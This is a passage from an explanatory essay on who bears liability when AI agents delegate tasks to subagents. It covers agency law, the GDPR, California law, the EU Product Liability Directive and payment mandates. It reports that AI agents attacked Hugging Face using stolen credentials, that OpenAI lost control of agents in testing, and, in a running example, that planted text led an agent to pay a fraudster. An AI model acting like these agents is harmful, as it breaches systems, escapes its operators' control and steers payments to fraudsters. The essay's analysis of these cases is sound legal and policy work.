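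A presumption of negligence would have helped them little. They would still have had to show that somebody read their messages and that this harmed them, using logs the intruders had altered. They would then have joined the other creditors of a bankrupt company. Paying even the EV minimum of $2,000 to one person at each of the roughly 300,000 affected addresses would have cost $600 million.

The eIDAS regulation requires qualified trust service providers to hold sufficient funds or suitable liability insurance. This requirement may matter more to victims than the presumption of fault.

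### When an agent in law appoints another

The law has dealt with human subagents for centuries. Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American case law, defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent has agreed to do for the principal. The agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and may appoint a subagent only with actual or apparent authority to do so.

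Agency is a legal relationship between persons, which can include companies, and both sides must agree to it. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense. A program can't agree to owe anyone a duty, and it has no money of its own to pay damages. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", even when a program malfunctions in a way its user didn't expect.

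Legal responsibility therefore runs through the operators. If A's operator agreed to buy parts for the firm and had authority to bring in B's operator, A's operator is responsible to the firm for what B's operator does. If one company ran all three programs, they would be its tools, and there would be no subagent.

This responsibility has two limits. First, A's operator answers for misconduct further down the chain but does not guarantee that every purchase will succeed, so the firm may have no claim if C's operator took all the care it owed. Second, if A merely introduced B and the firm then hired B itself, B's operator would be a second agent of the firm, and A's operator would be responsible only for its own mistakes, such as a careless recommendation. An automated "approve" button could change whether A or the firm hires B without anyone at the firm noticing.

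The companies may also not be agents of one another, and many contracts state that they aren't. *Overlaying Governance* instead uses a definition of delegation from contract law, in which a delegator transfers to a delegate a duty owed to a third party, the obligee. When B passes on the payment, B's operator is the delegator, C's operator is the delegate and A's operator is the obligee. In American contract law, the delegator generally still owes the duty unless the obligee agrees to release the delegator.

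### Written permission to subcontract

European data protection law has a more detailed model. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 28 sets three conditions for a processor that wants to bring in another:

1. The controller must give written permission in advance, either for a particular company or in general. With general permission, the processor must announce each change so that the controller can object.
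2. The processor must put the same data protection duties into its contract with the new company.
3. If the new company fails in those duties, the original processor remains fully liable to the controller.

These rules already apply to AI agents that handle personal data for somebody else. If the firm's order contained its employees' names and phone numbers, B's operator couldn't lawfully pass them to C's operator as a further processor without the firm's permission. If an agent chooses a subagent from an agent card it has just read, the firm has no time to object. The practical solution is probably to show the firm a list of approved companies in advance and have the authorization server refuse tokens to anyone else.

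The second condition addresses a failure earlier in the chain, where the firm's instruction to ask if in doubt never reached C. Under a GDPR-style rule, B's operator would be in breach as soon as it hired C without passing the instruction on, before any money went missing.

Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person harmed by how companies handle their data can claim full compensation from any controller or processor that bears some responsibility, without having to work out which company hired which. The companies then settle their shares among themselves.

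### California removes one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (Assembly Bill 316) has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from claiming that the AI autonomously caused the harm. An operator sued there therefore can't defend itself by arguing that its agent acted independently.

The three verbs cover many companies. All three operators used AI in the parts purchase, and the company that trained C's language model developed part of that AI. The firm also used an agent, which would matter if the purchase had harmed someone else.

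But the section doesn't make any of them liable. A defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others, which is why the law firm Baker Botts reads the ban as narrow. C's operator can't blame C's autonomy, but it can argue that B should have supplied a verified account number. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular planted text, though that would be hard to defend because prompt injection in general is so well known.

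### A product law that leaves out lost money

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It expressly includes software and will apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

The firm in the parts purchase would get nothing under the directive. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Property used exclusively for professional purposes is excluded, as is data used for professional purposes. The directive doesn't cover money paid to a fraudster, so a consumer who lost $2,800 in the same way would also have no claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article in the French trade press, also says that lost money isn't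 covered, and reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from an AI agent.

The directive would matter if a family's assistant delegated tidying their photo collection to a subagent that deleted the photos, and the subagent was defective because it didn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. The assistant's manufacturer is liable for a defective component, which can include a connected digital service, if the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection. It is unclear whether a manufacturer consents to a subagent that its product chooses mid-task from thousands of unfamiliar agents. A court might rule that a manufacturer consents to any subagent its assistant chooses if it designed the assistant to delegate, or it might require more specific consent.

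If both manufacturers are liable, the family can claim the whole loss from either, and whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other. A contract can't remove the family's right to claim. A manufacturer owes the same amount even if a third party, such as an attacker who planted text, contributed to the damage. The planted text might help show that the product was defective, since courts must consider cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it.

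The family would normally have to prove the defect, which is difficult with a language model. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions.

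The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and a member of the European Parliament who wants new rules discuss the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers were split over reviving the idea in October. For now, a business that loses money through a chain of agents has to rely on its contracts and national law.

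### California's suit against OpenAI

Contracts do not help a stranger whom an agent harms. Hugging Face had not hired the roughly 700 OpenAI agents that attacked it in July 2026, and they had no permission to enter its systems. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

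California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, an interference with rights the community shares. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 to the public. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) adds that the state accuses the company of answering subpoenas largely with public information and blog posts.

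OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found. The company said it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

The complaint focuses on what the company did before the attack, such as how it isolated and monitored its experiments. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability is one of the arguments that section 1714.46 still allows defendants to make, so the two sides would probably dispute it in an ordinary damages claim too.

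The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. But the state's suit is a poor way to compensate a particular victim. The state seeks court orders, the surrender of profits, restitution of money that OpenAI improperly obtained, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim for the cost of cleaning up its systems.

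### Signed mandates and payment disputes

Payment companies settle large numbers of small disputes out of court, so their methods may suit a $2,800 loss better than a lawsuit does. When a cardholder disputes a payment, the cardholder's bank can reclaim the money from the shop's bank, which then takes it from the shop. If the shop has gone bankrupt, its bank usually bears the loss, so the bank has a reason to investigate shops before accepting them and to hold back some of their money.

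Agents complicate these disputes because the cardholder may have approved a purchase only in general terms. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which it announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates to record what the user agreed to. In the first version, there were three kinds:

| Mandate | What it records |
|---|---|
| Intent | What the agent may buy while the user is away, and until when |
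| Cart | The exact goods, price and seller that the user approved |
| Payment | For the bank and card network, that an agent took part in the payment |

If a user signed the cart and later regrets the purchase, the signature is strong evidence that the user should pay. If the agent bought something outside the intent mandate, the mandate is evidence that the agent's operator or whoever accepted the order should pay. The payment network's rules and the law still determine who bears the loss, because the mandates only provide evidence.

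An intent mandate could include a list of permitted sellers, which would have ruled out the fraudulent supplier. If the firm had left the list empty, the signed mandate would have counted against it by showing that it had authorised a purchase from any seller. A small firm might not realise that it could lose the dispute by leaving an optional field blank.

Card networks have also used liability to change behaviour. In October 2015, American networks shifted the cost of counterfeit-card fraud in shops to the card's bank or the shop, whichever had failed to adopt chip technology. A network could similarly make an agent's operator pay for fraud if the operator ignored signed mandates and the other side supported them.

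C paid by bank transfer, which gives less protection, into an account whose number it found on a web page. Since October 2024, British rules have required payment companies to reimburse consumers and very small businesses up to £85,000 when fraudsters trick them into making certain transfers. The sending and receiving companies split the cost equally. This gives the receiving company a reason to look for fraudsters among its own customers, which nobody in the agents' chain could do. It isn't clear how the rules would apply if the fraudster deceived only the customer's software.

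### Four ways to allocate $2,800

A rule for losses affects how much care companies take as well as who ends up paying. Suppose C's operator could check each new supplier for $1, and that this would cut the chance of a $2,800 fraud from one payment in 1,000 to one in 10,000. On average the check would save

$2,800 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = $2.52

per payment, so it is worth doing. Whether C's operator does it depends on who bears the loss.

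If the principal pays, the firm absorbs the $2,800. This is the cheapest rule to run, because a lawsuit could easily cost more than the loss. The firm also chose to use agents and set the spending limit, and it knows which suppliers it already trusts. The rule encourages it to set low limits and approve suppliers in advance. But C's operator saves $1 by skipping the check and loses nothing when a fraud occurs. The firm would pay a little more for an agent that checks, but it didn't choose C and may not know that C exists.

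If each delegating company answers for the next, A's operator repays the firm, B's operator repays A's, and C's operator repays B's. Tomašev and colleagues favour this rule, under which liability follows the chain of contracts and no company can excuse itself by blaming a subcontractor. The firm deals only with the company it hired. C's operator bears the final cost, so it will spend $1 to save $2.52, and every company above it has a reason to choose its subcontractor carefully. In its strict form, the rule goes further than agency law or the GDPR because it makes companies pay even when nobody below them did anything wrong.

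This works only if the contracts match. Suppose C's standard terms cap its liability at the fees a customer has paid in the past year, and B's operator has paid $300. B's operator owes $2,800 to the company above it but recovers only $300, so it bears $2,500 of a loss that C's operator could have prevented most cheaply. The $1 check now saves C's operator only 27 cents on average, so C's operator will probably skip it.

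Making the company at fault pay seems fairest, because careful operators then don't have to pay for the mistakes of careless ones. A court could compare the cost of the check with the loss it would prevent and find that C's operator was careless to skip it. It could also find that B's operator should have passed on the firm's instruction. But fault can be hard to prove. Somebody might have to run C hundreds of times to show why it paid, which makes little sense for $2,800. If nobody was careless, the firm bears the loss. The rule also gives operators little reason to exceed the court's standard.

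Joint liability lets the firm collect everything from any of the three operators, which then divide the cost among themselves. It works best for a victim who can't see inside the chain, because the operators have the records and can argue about them without delaying payment. But if they divide the loss equally, C's operator saves only a third of $2.52, or 84 cents, by making the $1 check, so it won't make it. Dividing the loss by fault would restore the incentive but bring back the problem of proving fault. Large operators might also refuse to work with small specialists for fear of having to pay the specialists' share.

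Now suppose B's operator is insolvent and can pay its creditors only ten cents on the dollar. The table is based on two more assumptions. Under the fault rule, a court blames B's and C's operators equally and makes each pay only its own half. Under joint liability, A's and C's operators split whatever B's operator can't pay.

| Rule | Who bears the loss if all can pay | Who bears it if B's operator is insolvent |
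|---|---|---|
| The principal pays | The firm: $2,800 | The firm: $2,800 |
| Each company answers for the next | C's operator: $2,800 | A's operator: $2,520; C's operator still owes $2,800 to B's estate |
| The company at fault pays | B's and C's operators: $1,400 each | C's operator: $1,400; B's operator: $140; the firm: $1,260 |
| All are jointly liable | Each operator: $933 | A's and C's operators: $1,353 each; B's operator: $93 |

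In the second row, C's operator may have to pay $2,800 into the estate of B's operator, but A's operator gets only $280 of it. The rest goes to other creditors. The companies could avoid this by agreeing that A's operator may claim directly from C's if B's fails. Without that agreement, C's operator still has its incentive, but most of the money doesn't reach the company that repaid the firm.

### Liability firebreaks

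Tomašev and colleagues argue that nobody can reasonably expect a user to audit a distant subagent in a long chain. They propose "liability firebreaks", points fixed by contract at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain, in effect insuring the user, or stop and ask the human principal for renewed authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as financial trades.

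Software has no money, so its operator has to accept liability. If B's operator did so in the parts purchase, it would have to pay for C's mistake and couldn't send the claimant on to C's operator. Tomašev and colleagues call this liability "non-transitive". B's operator should still be able to recover the money from C's operator afterwards, which their chain-of-contracts approach allows. Without that right, C's operator would have much less reason to pay for the $1 check.

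An operator can keep a promise to insure the user only if it has the money. One solution is for the operator to put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the job is over. In the version Tomašev and colleagues describe, the delegating party has a fixed period to challenge the result and must post a matching bond to do so. Human experts or AI agents then decide any dispute that software can't resolve. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, also want to tie collateral to an agent's actions in advance, because in some financial systems a single bad decision can drain an account before arbitration begins.

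Escrow can protect the claimant if B's operator becomes insolvent, provided the operator's other creditors can't reach the money, but it is expensive. If capital costs 5% a year, holding $3,000 for a week costs about $2.88, while the expected loss with the supplier check in place is only 28 cents per payment. Insurance should be much cheaper, because one pool of money can cover many jobs that are unlikely to fail together. But text that hijacks C for all its customers at once could produce up to $30 million in claims, so an insurer would probably cap its cover for such an event.

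Asking the human principal for approval requires no money but creates other problems. A chain with 1,110 subagents could produce 1,110 requests, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who see too many alarms stop reading them. They also warn against a "moral crumple zone", where a person without real control serves mainly to take the blame. If B asks the firm "May I use agent C?", the firm has no good way to decide, yet its approval could later count against it.

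A better request would be "May I pay $2,800 to this supplier, at this account number?" because the firm can check those details. Firebreaks would therefore work best just before a payment or another irreversible action, and only where the person who approves it can check the details.

### Should liability follow permission?

One option is for liability to pass down the chain with permission. The company that receives the power to pay is closest to the payment and often best placed to prevent a mistake. Permissions also have limits, so C's operator could see from its token that it risked no more than $3,000.

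A delegator keeps its own permission when it authorises another agent. After B authorises C, B can still pay suppliers itself and can usually withdraw C's permission. If B's operator stopped being liable once B authorised C, it could set up a company with $100 in its account, let that company run C, and escape responsibility for every payment C made. The rules for CAs, human subagents and data processors all prevent this by keeping the delegator responsible.

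The size of a permission is also a poor guide to the size of a loss, since one permitted email could reveal a trade secret worth millions. Some harms have no grant to trace, as when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face without anyone's authorisation. A rule based on permission alone would also exempt C's operator if C only gave B careless advice and B paid with its own token.

The more defensible principle is that delegation adds a responsible company without releasing the one above it. For business customers such as the firm, the best default is probably for each company to answer for the next. This should come with matching contracts, insurance and a direct claim against the next company if one fails. The firm would recover its $2,800 from A's operator, and C's operator would normally bear the loss in the end. If B's operator had promised to supply a verified account number and didn't,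 it should bear the loss instead.

Strangers need a different rule because they have no contract with anyone in the chain. Joint liability among the companies responsible, as in Article 82 of the GDPR, would let a victim recover damages without first reconstructing the whole chain. A solvent company would sometimes have to pay for an insolvent partner, but it had a chance to choose its partners or ask for proof of insurance, and the stranger did not.
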